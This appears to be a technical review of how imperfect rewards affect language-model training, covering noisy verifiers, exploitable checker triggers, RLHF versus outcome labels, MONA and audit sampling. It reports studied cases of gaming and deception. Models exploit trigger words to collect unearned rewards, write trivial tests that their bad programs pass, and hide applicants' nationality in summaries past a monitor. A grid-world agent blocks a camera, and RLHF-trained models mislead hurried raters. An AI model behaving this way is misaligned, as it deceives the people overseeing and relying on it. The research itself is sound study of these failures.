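Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how far this can go. A detector's ROC curve plots the share of good outputs it accepts, $T$, against the share of bad outputs it accepts, $F$, as the cutoff changes. If $\pi$ is the share of attempts that are good, the share of accepted outputs that are good is

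$$A = \frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}$$

As the cutoff rises, $T$ and $F$ usually both shrink towards zero, and their ratio approaches the slope of the curve at its origin. In the example, a slope of 90 limits accuracy to 48%, however many attempts are made, and reaching 90% accuracy would take a slope of 891. Accuracy can reach 100% only if some good outputs score higher than every bad one.

Taking the highest-scoring of $N$ attempts has the same ceiling. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score always implies better odds, this method is also no more efficient than a cutoff that uses the same average number of attempts.

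A trial with few attempts is weak evidence of how accurate selection can become with many. Choosing the better of two attempts raises accuracy by $\pi(1-\pi)(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$, where $\pi$ is the accuracy of a single attempt. This gain depends on how well the detector ranks outputs in general, whereas the gain from choosing among hundreds depends on its very highest scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that results from few attempts are compatible with accuracy approaching any value from 0% to 100% as the number of attempts grows. Even with a concave curve, such results can't show whether a detector has stopped helping or will eventually be perfect. In their experiments on school-level mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter detector matched a 32-billion-parameter one when there were few attempts to choose from, but did worse than the larger one when there were more.

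Choosing from more attempts can make the result worse. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad in a way that earns the highest scores. The highest-scoring of 10 attempts will be one of these about 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 63% of the time. This is over-optimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied in learned reward models in 2022. According to *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they found that the distance a model had moved from its starting point predicted the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward.

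Errors also build up when a detector steers a solution step by step. If it wrongly rejects a sound line of reasoning 2% of the time at each step, only about 36% of sound lines survive 50 steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from this problem and notes that seemingly harmless errors can make standard methods fail badly.

### Training on random errors

Training can have the same limit as selection. Suppose the reward is the detector's accept-or-reject verdict, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Dorner and colleagues prove that as the penalty approaches zero, the best possible model produces the same outputs as resampling until acceptance. In the first example, a third of that model's answers would still be bad.

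That result assumes the detector always gives the same output the same verdict. If its errors are random, training can do better than selection. If a bad kind of solution passes 5% of the time and a good kind passes 90% of the time, their average rewards are 0.05 and 0.9, so over many attempts training favours the good kind.

Rad and colleagues describe this process with an equation. Let $p$ be the share of a model's attempts at a problem that are bad, and let $J$ be the checker's Youden index. With one good and one bad kind of solution,

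$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Bad solutions die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative, and at zero the model drifts. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", since noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

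They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping test verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
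| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of $J$ did determine whether the model improved or got worse. But no noisy run had caught up with the clean one when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment is better evidence about how fast models learn from noisy rewards than about where they end up. The collapse was also larger than the equation predicts. A $J$ of −0.1 should move the model at most about a tenth as fast as a perfect checker, but it moved the model further. Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong answers, which automatically got zero reward, may have added more false negatives.

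They also estimate that a checker with a $J$ of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. This understates the delay late in training. For example, a checker that rejects 10% of correct answers and makes no other mistakes has a $J$ of 0.9. If half of the model's answers are wrong at the start, the equation implies that training with this checker takes about twice as long as with a perfect one to get errors down to 1%, and about 17 times as long to reach 0.01%. When nearly every answer is right, a perfect checker's rewards hardly vary, so normalisation magnifies the effect of the few remaining mistakes. Random rejections keep the rewards varying, so normalisation magnifies that effect much less. With a fixed training budget, a delay this long looks the same as a lower final accuracy.

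The equation also suggests that, for a given $J$, false positives should do more harm than false negatives on problems that the model gets right less than half the time, and less harm on easier ones. This is because learning is faster when the rewards vary less. On a problem that the model usually gets wrong, a checker that makes only false negatives gives few positive rewards, so the rewards vary little, while one that makes only false positives gives a mixture. The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 fit this, since the model solved few of the problems and learned less from the checker with false positives. Rad and colleagues' advice that false positives are especially dangerous may therefore apply mainly to hard problems.

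Noise slows learning without changing the final accuracy only if training also has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, the model settles at a point that depends on $J$, so even random noise lowers its final accuracy.

### How much noise training tolerates

Papers reporting experiments on this question have opposite titles. In one of the optimistic papers, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on a random share of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions reversed, the Qwen2.5-7B model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. With 50% reversed, the model learned nothing, as expected when $J$ is zero.

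In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, their main kind of noise randomly either reversed the test results for all attempts at it or left them all unchanged. At noise rates up to 20%, the model scored within 1 point of a run without noise. It lost 2.0 points at 30%, and far more at 40%. They tested on only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

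This kind of noise does unusually little harm. Reversing a whole group turns every answer's weight $A_i$ into $-A_i$, so at 20% noise the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of the clean one, in the same direction. Reversing individual attempts or individual test results also changes the mix of rewards within the group, which distorts the normalised weights. At only 10% noise, these errors lowered the model's best score by 3.6 and 4.6 points, though Plesner and colleagues ran each setting only twice.

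Zhu and Kang rechecked a set of supposedly wrong answer keys that had given good results in earlier work, and found that at least 16% of the keys were right. They removed the correct keys and trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong keys. This model was 9% less accurate on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When they used random numbers as keys, the model became worse than it had been before training.

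The papers' results are more alike than their titles suggest. The losses were 2.0 points with 30% of groups reversed, 3.8 points with 40% of questions reversed, and a little over 3% with half of the keys wrong. With 10% of keys wrong, Zhu and Kang's model lost about 1.5 points on average across benchmarks. They call noisy data destructive mostly because of their results with every key wrong, a condition no developer would create on purpose.

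The percentages also measure different things. Reversing the verdicts on a question rewards every wrong answer to it, whereas a wrong key rewards only the answers that match it. If 40% of wrong answers match the wrong key, a dataset with half of its keys wrong has an average $J$ of (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, while reversing the verdicts on half of the questions gives an average of zero. However, a wrong key stays wrong every time the problem is repeated, so training longer doesn't average out the error.

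The experiment also shows a limit of the $J$ rule. When every answer key is wrong, $J$ is negative on every training problem where a wrong answer can match the key. Yet the trained model beat the untrained one on new problems when each model had one attempt per problem. A model can pick up useful habits, such as the expected answer format, from problems where the reward favours wrong answers.

### Budget and choice of model

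Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested whether more compute can make up for noise. They trained two small Qwen models on school-level mathematics with 36 combinations of error rates and 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem. For the larger model, doubling the attempts added about 3.4 points, but runs with noise still scored lower than runs without it. They concluded that more compute can't make up the difference.

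Mitsuhashi and colleagues report a more encouraging result in their appendix. With 30% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers mislabelled, the larger model did better with 64 attempts per problem than with a perfect checker and 4 attempts. Extra computation therefore made up for the noise, but it took 16 times as many attempts. These runs don't contradict Rad and colleagues, who make a claim about long training without a penalty. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used a penalty, made one pass through the data, and varied the number of attempts instead of the number of training steps.

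They also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but their fitted equations barely support this. A false negative rate of 50% lowers the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by about 2 points more than a false positive rate of 50% does, but it lowers the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score by about 4 points less. The smaller model gets fewer problems right, so Rad and colleagues' equation would predict roughly this reversal. However, each setting was run only once, and the larger model's equation predicts better results with moderate noise of either kind than with a perfect checker, which may mean that the equation fits poorly.

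The choice of model can matter more than the noise rate. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and the rate. Those runs used a fixed budget and a penalty but not clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' work with 30% of questions reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

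*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) traces such differences between Qwen and Llama models to the data they were trained on before reinforcement learning. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math had trained it on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. After further training on mathematical text, a Llama model responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen did.

An extreme case started a separate dispute. *Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15 to 20 points or more on MATH-500 from completely random or incorrect rewards. In Gupta and Joshi's account, random rewards added 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones, but Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. There are three competing explanations:

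- Clipping may amplify a habit the model already had, of reasoning in a style like computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, whereas Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%.
- Strong models may improve under random rewards anyway, since some models outside the Qwen family gained too.

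The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test, which favours the second explanation but doesn't rule out the others. Whichever explanation is right, a higher score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that the training labels were good.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

If the checker's mistakes depend on a feature of the output, the model can learn to produce that feature. Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a perfect checker is available for comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps of 256 answers each, building one kind of error at a time into the checker. The table gives each model's accuracy on new sums.

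| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
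| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up with similar accuracy. In a plateau, it improves and then stops improving, and in a collapse, its accuracy falls. OLMo was still 13.5 points short after random rejections, so calling its result a delay is partly a prediction that it would catch up.

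False negatives caused only delays because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English did no lasting harm, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified.

The plateaus occurred because the checker that accepted near misses was rewarding almost every answer by about step 50. With the rewards all the same, training did not push the model from nearly right answers to exactly right ones.

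The two trigger words led to different results because of what the model wrote with them. A model that learned to write "Certainly" put it at the start and then worked through the sum as before, mostly correctly. When a model learned to write "python", it produced something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result, so training rewarded it for abandoning the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage. They take all outputs that contain trigger $t$, a set $S_t$, and average the weights $A^*$ that a perfect checker would have given them:

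$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Suppose one of four attempts is right. The right attempt has a weight of +1.73, and each wrong attempt has a weight of −0.58. If the trigger appears in the right attempt and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is 0.58. The conditional advantage is −0.58 if the trigger appears only in wrong attempts. A positive value means the trigger tends to accompany right answers.

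They then ran the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, each of which the untrained model already used in 5% to 15% of its outputs. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
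| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that accompanies right answers spreads along with them, and accuracy plateaus. A phrase that accompanies wrong answers tends to die out before the model can exploit it if it is rare, and training then goes almost as well as with a perfect checker. If the phrase is common, it comes to dominate the outputs. In the last row, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem.

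The initial error rate does not predict these outcomes. The phrases "To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common, but final accuracy differed by 66 points. At the start, the checker that accepted "reason step by" wrongly accepted at most 15% of bad answers and rejected no good ones, so its $J$ was at least 0.85. If its errors had been random, a $J$ that high would have meant fast and successful learning.

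A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers can still produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that their checker accepted, allowing only those above the right answer or only those below it. The initial false positive rate fell, but the models ended up worse. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range trains the model to guess too high or too low.

When the trigger "python" produced the undeserved reward only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. At 50%, both models stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost normally.

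Using a perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to turn plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger but also learned to solve the problem.

The main outcomes were the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. They were less consistent in an instruction-tuned model. That model never wrote "python", so training could not reinforce it, but most of the checkers that accepted near misses made the model collapse. All of these errors were artificial and limited to a single task. A real checker may have many weaknesses at once, and nobody can list the triggers in advance to calculate their conditional advantage.

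### When the checker is a model

Huang and colleagues found the same problem with real checkers in 2025, when they compared rule-based checkers with language models that judge answers. The language models were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit, and Egashira and colleagues note that training with them gave worse results. Gupta and Joshi add that with one language model fine-tuned as a checker, reward and true accuracy diverged at around step 450. In up to 78% of cases, simple patterns fooled checkers that write out a judgement, while checkers that only output a score resisted them well.

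This makes sense because rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and a model can learn to avoid those rejections. A learned checker may make fewer mistakes overall, but more of them involve accepting wrong answers, and its accuracy on a fixed set doesn't show whether a model in training can find and exploit those mistakes. A quality detector trained on outcome labels is also a learned checker, so high accuracy on held-out labels isn't enough to show that it is safe to use as a reward.

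Plesner and colleagues also replaced their tests with language models that predicted the test results. The best score with a 30-billion-parameter checker was 0.871, close to the 0.900 with real tests, but the best score with a 4-billion-parameter checker was only 0.704. They ran each checker once, and the two differed in both the number and kinds of mistakes they made.

Gupta and Joshi describe worse failures. In one study, 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock phrase, which the judge wrongly accepted. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But some systematic errors stay harmless. In Zhang's Python experiment, for example, the models did not learn to exploit the errors of the weak tests.

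Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 such studies that the kind of outcome depends on the structure of the errors and its severity depends on their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that a model can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that it can't trigger cause gradual or limited losses. This reading of the evidence is reasonable and explains most of the conflict between the optimistic and pessimistic papers. But Gupta and Joshi take the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so their survey extends that idea to more cases and doesn't confirm it independently. It is also easier to classify an error as exploitable once a model has exploited it.

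The studies are narrow. Most use mathematics problems, few train models with more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. None trains a model as an agent on long tasks.

The evidence relies heavily on Qwen models, so it may understate the harm from noise and overstate how readily models in general find and exploit a checker's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a level of random noise that Qwen tolerated. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers first trained models on examples that included a few cases of cheating. Two Qwen models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, but Llama-3.1-8B largely did not.

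## Whether human judgement is a better source of labels

A developer whose model has learned to exploit a checker might replace the checker with people. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare the model's outputs, a detector learns to predict their judgements, and the detector's score becomes the reward. Researchers disagree about whether this is safer than rewarding outcomes.

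### The case for outcomes

1. People misjudge work that they can't check.
2. A model trained for people's approval learns to win approval, whether or not its work is good.
3. A measured outcome doesn't depend on how convincing the work looks.
4. Outcomes are therefore the safer label.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the most ambitious case against relying on human judgement. It objects to what it calls human prejudgement, where an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters underrate, which limits its performance. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which come from the agent's environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or resting heart rate for a health assistant. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000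 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

They count a human judgement as a grounded reward if it comes after the consequences. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty provides one, while an expert who judges the recipe by reading it does not.

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, so a model can outperform its raters and still get high ratings. A detector can also be more accurate than its labels if their errors are random. Silver and Sutton's claim that human judgement puts an "impenetrable" ceiling on performance is therefore too strong, but the ceiling is real for strategies that look wrong to experts and turn out to be right.

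Many of the signals that Silver and Sutton suggest, such as likes, visits, sales and profit, depend on how convincing something looks. They propose a neural network that combines such signals to suit each user's goal and is adjusted over time according to the user's satisfaction. But this makes human approval the final standard again, and an agent could raise reported satisfaction by only seeming helpful. They acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act over long periods. A reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts their picture of future AI but strongly disputes that anyone knows how to make such systems follow instructions or care about people.

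### Models that learn to persuade

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model more persuasive without making it more correct. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, a model wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and didn't know whether the model had produced it before or after training.

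| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, detector trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, detector trained on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

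Correctness barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. If half the answers were right, Youden's J fell from 0.14 to −0.17, so the evaluators' judgements would on average have rewarded wrong answers over right ones. Evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

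Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and people's false positive rate rose much less. This comparison favours outcome labels, but only error-free ones, because the answer key and tests that supplied the labels also defined correctness.

The third row shows that outcome labels can also lead to convincing wrong programs when the automatic check is weak. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a detector, so they rewarded passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

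A replication casts doubt on the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The detector that supplied the reward never received the story. When Chandna et al. reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The model could learn little except how to sound right, because it usually couldn't work out the answer and the detector couldn't check it.

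They then repeated the training with the full stories, the detector based on general preferences, and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original study it had stayed near 50%. A reward based on human preferences therefore made the model more accurate when both the model and the detector had access to the evidence.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their control run doesn't support this. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the older model or its prompting must have contributed to the effect. They also tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study.

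*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that cutting off long inputs is common in practice, and that hiding the story imitates a rater with no time to read it. This fairly describes many raters, but the finding then applies only to judges who can't check the work.

Other evidence suggests that the risk is real. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80% but also increased misleading language, including a 9.8% rise in weasel words on questions about politics. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can make a model agree more with its users. People are also easy to mislead. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), two models arguing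 for wrong answers cut participants' accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 points compared with a control condition. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading models in real products.

### The case for judging the process

1. An outcome doesn't show how a model achieved it.
2. Training on outcomes therefore rewards any means that work, including means that nobody would endorse.
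3. In long or high-stakes tasks, the outcome may come too late, or the model may be able to fake it.
4. People should therefore judge the process instead.

Stuhlmüller and Byun make this case in *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the AI research organisation Ought. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. They suggest building AI systems in the same way, by breaking a long task into short ones that people can judge. For instance, to find out whether iron supplements help someone, a system could search for trials, discard those with a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest.

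Human judgement matters most as a source of labels where outcome data are very expensive or impossible to collect, as with the effects of a vaccine over several decades. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry that AI trained on quick outcomes will become better at holding people's attention than at planning or policy. They also expect capable systems to game outcome measures, for example by tampering with sensors.

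They concede that training a whole system on one metric almost always gives a better score on that metric. Mathematics is a partial exception, since labels on each step beat labels on the final answer in Lightman and colleagues' tests. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* leaves open whether this holds in other fields.

### What MONA tested

*Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that one version of the idea now also goes by the name MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed it into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ to maximise its immediate reward plus all later rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

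$$r(s_i,a_i) + E\Bigl[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Bigr]$$

MONA instead maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

In one experiment in a simple grid world, an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both. If this takes ten extra steps, the plan gains 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 extra points under ordinary training. Under MONA, the extra point comes too late to count towards the decision to block the camera, and an overseer who sees no use in blocking it won't approve. The agent trained with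 MONA didn't learn to block the camera.

The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash:

- The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which it had to get past its own tests. A judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and bad programs that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
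- The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. With MONA, it didn't.

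These experiments support limiting how far ahead training optimises, but they are weaker evidence for human judgement, because no people judged the steps. Language models supplied the approval in two of them. In the grid world, approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, which assumes an overseer who knows a good plan. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results hardly changed. The short horizon seems to have prevented the cheating in that task, and the approval seems to have contributed little. Farquhar and colleagues also relied on an outcome, success on better tests, to show that MONA had produced better programs.

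The method stops working if approval depends on results. In another loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, and the result determined the approval for each summary. The model again learned to encode nationality, this time in a way the frozen copy responded to. Math-Shepherd's step labels also depend on results, since they score a step by what happens when another model continues from it. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such labels from their definition of approval. Forecasts can cause the same problem. If an overseer relied on a prediction market, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the trick without understanding it.

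MONA also gives up some capability. In a game of Go against Lee Sedol, the AlphaGo system played "Move 37", which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it. In Go, a strange move that wins is a good move, because winning is exactly the target. But when the reward leaves out something people care about, a strange plan that gets a high reward may be brilliant or harmful, and people may be unable to tell which. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered the risks too small to justify using MONA on the systems of the time.

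The method doesn't help when a single step is enough to mislead. A model can still flatter its user in one reply, or write a program that looks up the expected test results. Training also still rewards the model for making each step look good to the overseer. Judging the process therefore depends on people being able to evaluate each step, and those who favor training on outcomes doubt that people can.

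### Human labels are proxies too

When people label an item, they record a judgement about it, which may differ from the quality that the developers want. Search engines offer a good test, because the person who typed a query can say whether a result helped. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, compared several kinds of labeller with such searchers at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Closely supervised crowd workers were 19% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate, at a twentieth of the typical crowd workers' cost. (GPT-4 had an advantage, since the researchers chose its instructions by how well its labels matched those of real searchers.)

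Hired labellers introduce both label noise and proxy mismatch. Some of their error looks like noise. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which people who judged a document twice agreed with their own first label only 52% of the time. Labellers can also cause proxy mismatch, as a checker can, by misunderstanding a whole class of queries. For example, someone who types the name of a website usually wants to go there, and labellers who don't realise this will undervalue the site's own page. Collecting more labels from the same people won't fix this.

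Ratings of values may be even less reliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency skewed ratings in a particular direction, so averaging more ratings wouldn't remove the skew. However, dropping annotators also changes whose views count, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily better.

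In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people stated a preference between texts, and the researcher secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many of the original preferences were weakly held, though it doesn't show that they were worthless. Developers may not know how serious the problem is in their own data. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers don't report in their methods how often annotators agreed.

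### Quick ratings and considered judgement

Much of the evidence against human labels concerns people in a hurry. In Wen and colleagues' study, the correct answers to the story questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so that part of the study measured hurried people's judgements against these groups' answers.

Giving evaluators more time isn't enough if the detector can't see the evidence. One of the two detectors for the story questions was trained on labels from evaluators who had no time limit, but neither detector received the story, and training with this one increased the acceptance of wrong answers as much as training with the other. People who judged programs could run them, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540 before training), but they still made more mistakes.

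Judges also need to be asked the right question. The maintainers in METR's study were deciding whether to accept code into their project, so they read whole patches and found faults that the tests had missed. In the liver scan study, however, asking readers to rate image quality proved misleading. And if only a machine will use an image, as with the ultrasound scans, the machine's assessment can differ from people's without being wrong.

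Considered judgement is also too slow to label the millions of answers in a training run like DeepSeek's, so developers can use it for only a small share of them.

### Which premises hold for which tasks

Each argument is sound for some tasks and fails for others, depending on four facts about the task:

| Task | Can people check the work? | Can persuasion change the outcome? | Do the means matter? | Does the outcome come in time? |
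|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a vetted statement | Not if it is very long | No | Rarely | Yes |
| School mathematics | Yes | No | Yes, if people rely on the reasoning | Yes |
| Changes to software | Partly, with time and tools | No | Yes, because others must maintain the code | Test results do, maintenance costs don't |
| Recommending posts | Users can judge their own experience | Yes | Yes, because angry posts also attract attention | Clicks do, long-term use doesn't |
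| Policy over decades | Only the reasoning | Not if people measure it well | Yes | No |

The case for outcomes is strongest for formal proofs, because a proof's style cannot affect whether the proof checker accepts it. The case is weakest for recommending posts, where the easiest outcomes to record are people's reactions. There, a user's considered report is a better label than a click or a stranger's rating, and it meets Silver and Sutton's definition of a grounded reward.

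Test results and human review catch different faults in software. If the model writes its own tests, as in the MONA experiment, it can fake the outcome, so someone else has to check the tests.

When a policy's effects take decades to appear, people have to judge the process because no outcome will arrive in time to train on. For the same reason, nobody can measure how accurate their judgements are. Short-term outcomes are a risky substitute because they can suggest the opposite of the long-term result, as they did when Facebook removed its penalties for low-quality content.

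## Checking a proxy against human judgement and repairing it

Developers can measure how far outcome labels are off by collecting careful human judgements on a few hundred items that also have outcome labels. This audit set gives them the outside information they need to tell label noise from proxy mismatch.

### Drawing the audit set

The first draw should be random. Suppose a checker has labelled 10,000 items and marked 62% of them good, so the labels average 0.62. A developer draws 200 more items at random from the same source, runs the checker on them, and asks experts to judge each one:

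| | Experts say good | Experts say bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked good | 92 | 30 | 122 |
| Marked bad | 4 | 74 | 78 |

The checker accepts 61% of these items and the experts accept 48%. If the experts are right, the checker wrongly accepts 30 of the 104 items they reject, a false positive rate of 29%, and wrongly rejects 4 of the 96 they accept, a false negative rate of 4%. The developer can then read the 34 items on which the checker and the experts disagree to see whether the errors share a feature.

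A random sample contains few examples of a rare error. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of a set of postings have the property of interest, and a language model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 misses, among many more correct rejections. The paper recommends sampling both accepted and rejected items, and concentrating the sample of rejected items where misses are likely.

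Developers of quality detectors have another reason not to sample purely at random. Errors among the highest-scoring items do the most damage, because a filter keeps those items and training reinforces them. A random sample of 200 includes only about 20 items from the top tenth, so the developer could instead draw 100 at random from the top tenth and 100 from the rest. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tests a more flexible design, in which a model predicts where auditing will be most informative and most of the sample is drawn there, while 30% is still drawn purely at random. If the predictions are bad, the design saves less auditing, but the error bars stay valid.

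### Correcting the average

The simplest use of an audit is to correct the share of good items. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average of the plentiful labels and add the average gap between judgement and label in the audit:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y'_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-Y'_j)=0.62+(0.48-0.61)=0.49$$

The 95% error bar combines the uncertainty of the two averages:

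$$0.49\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-Y'}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{Y'}}{N}}$$

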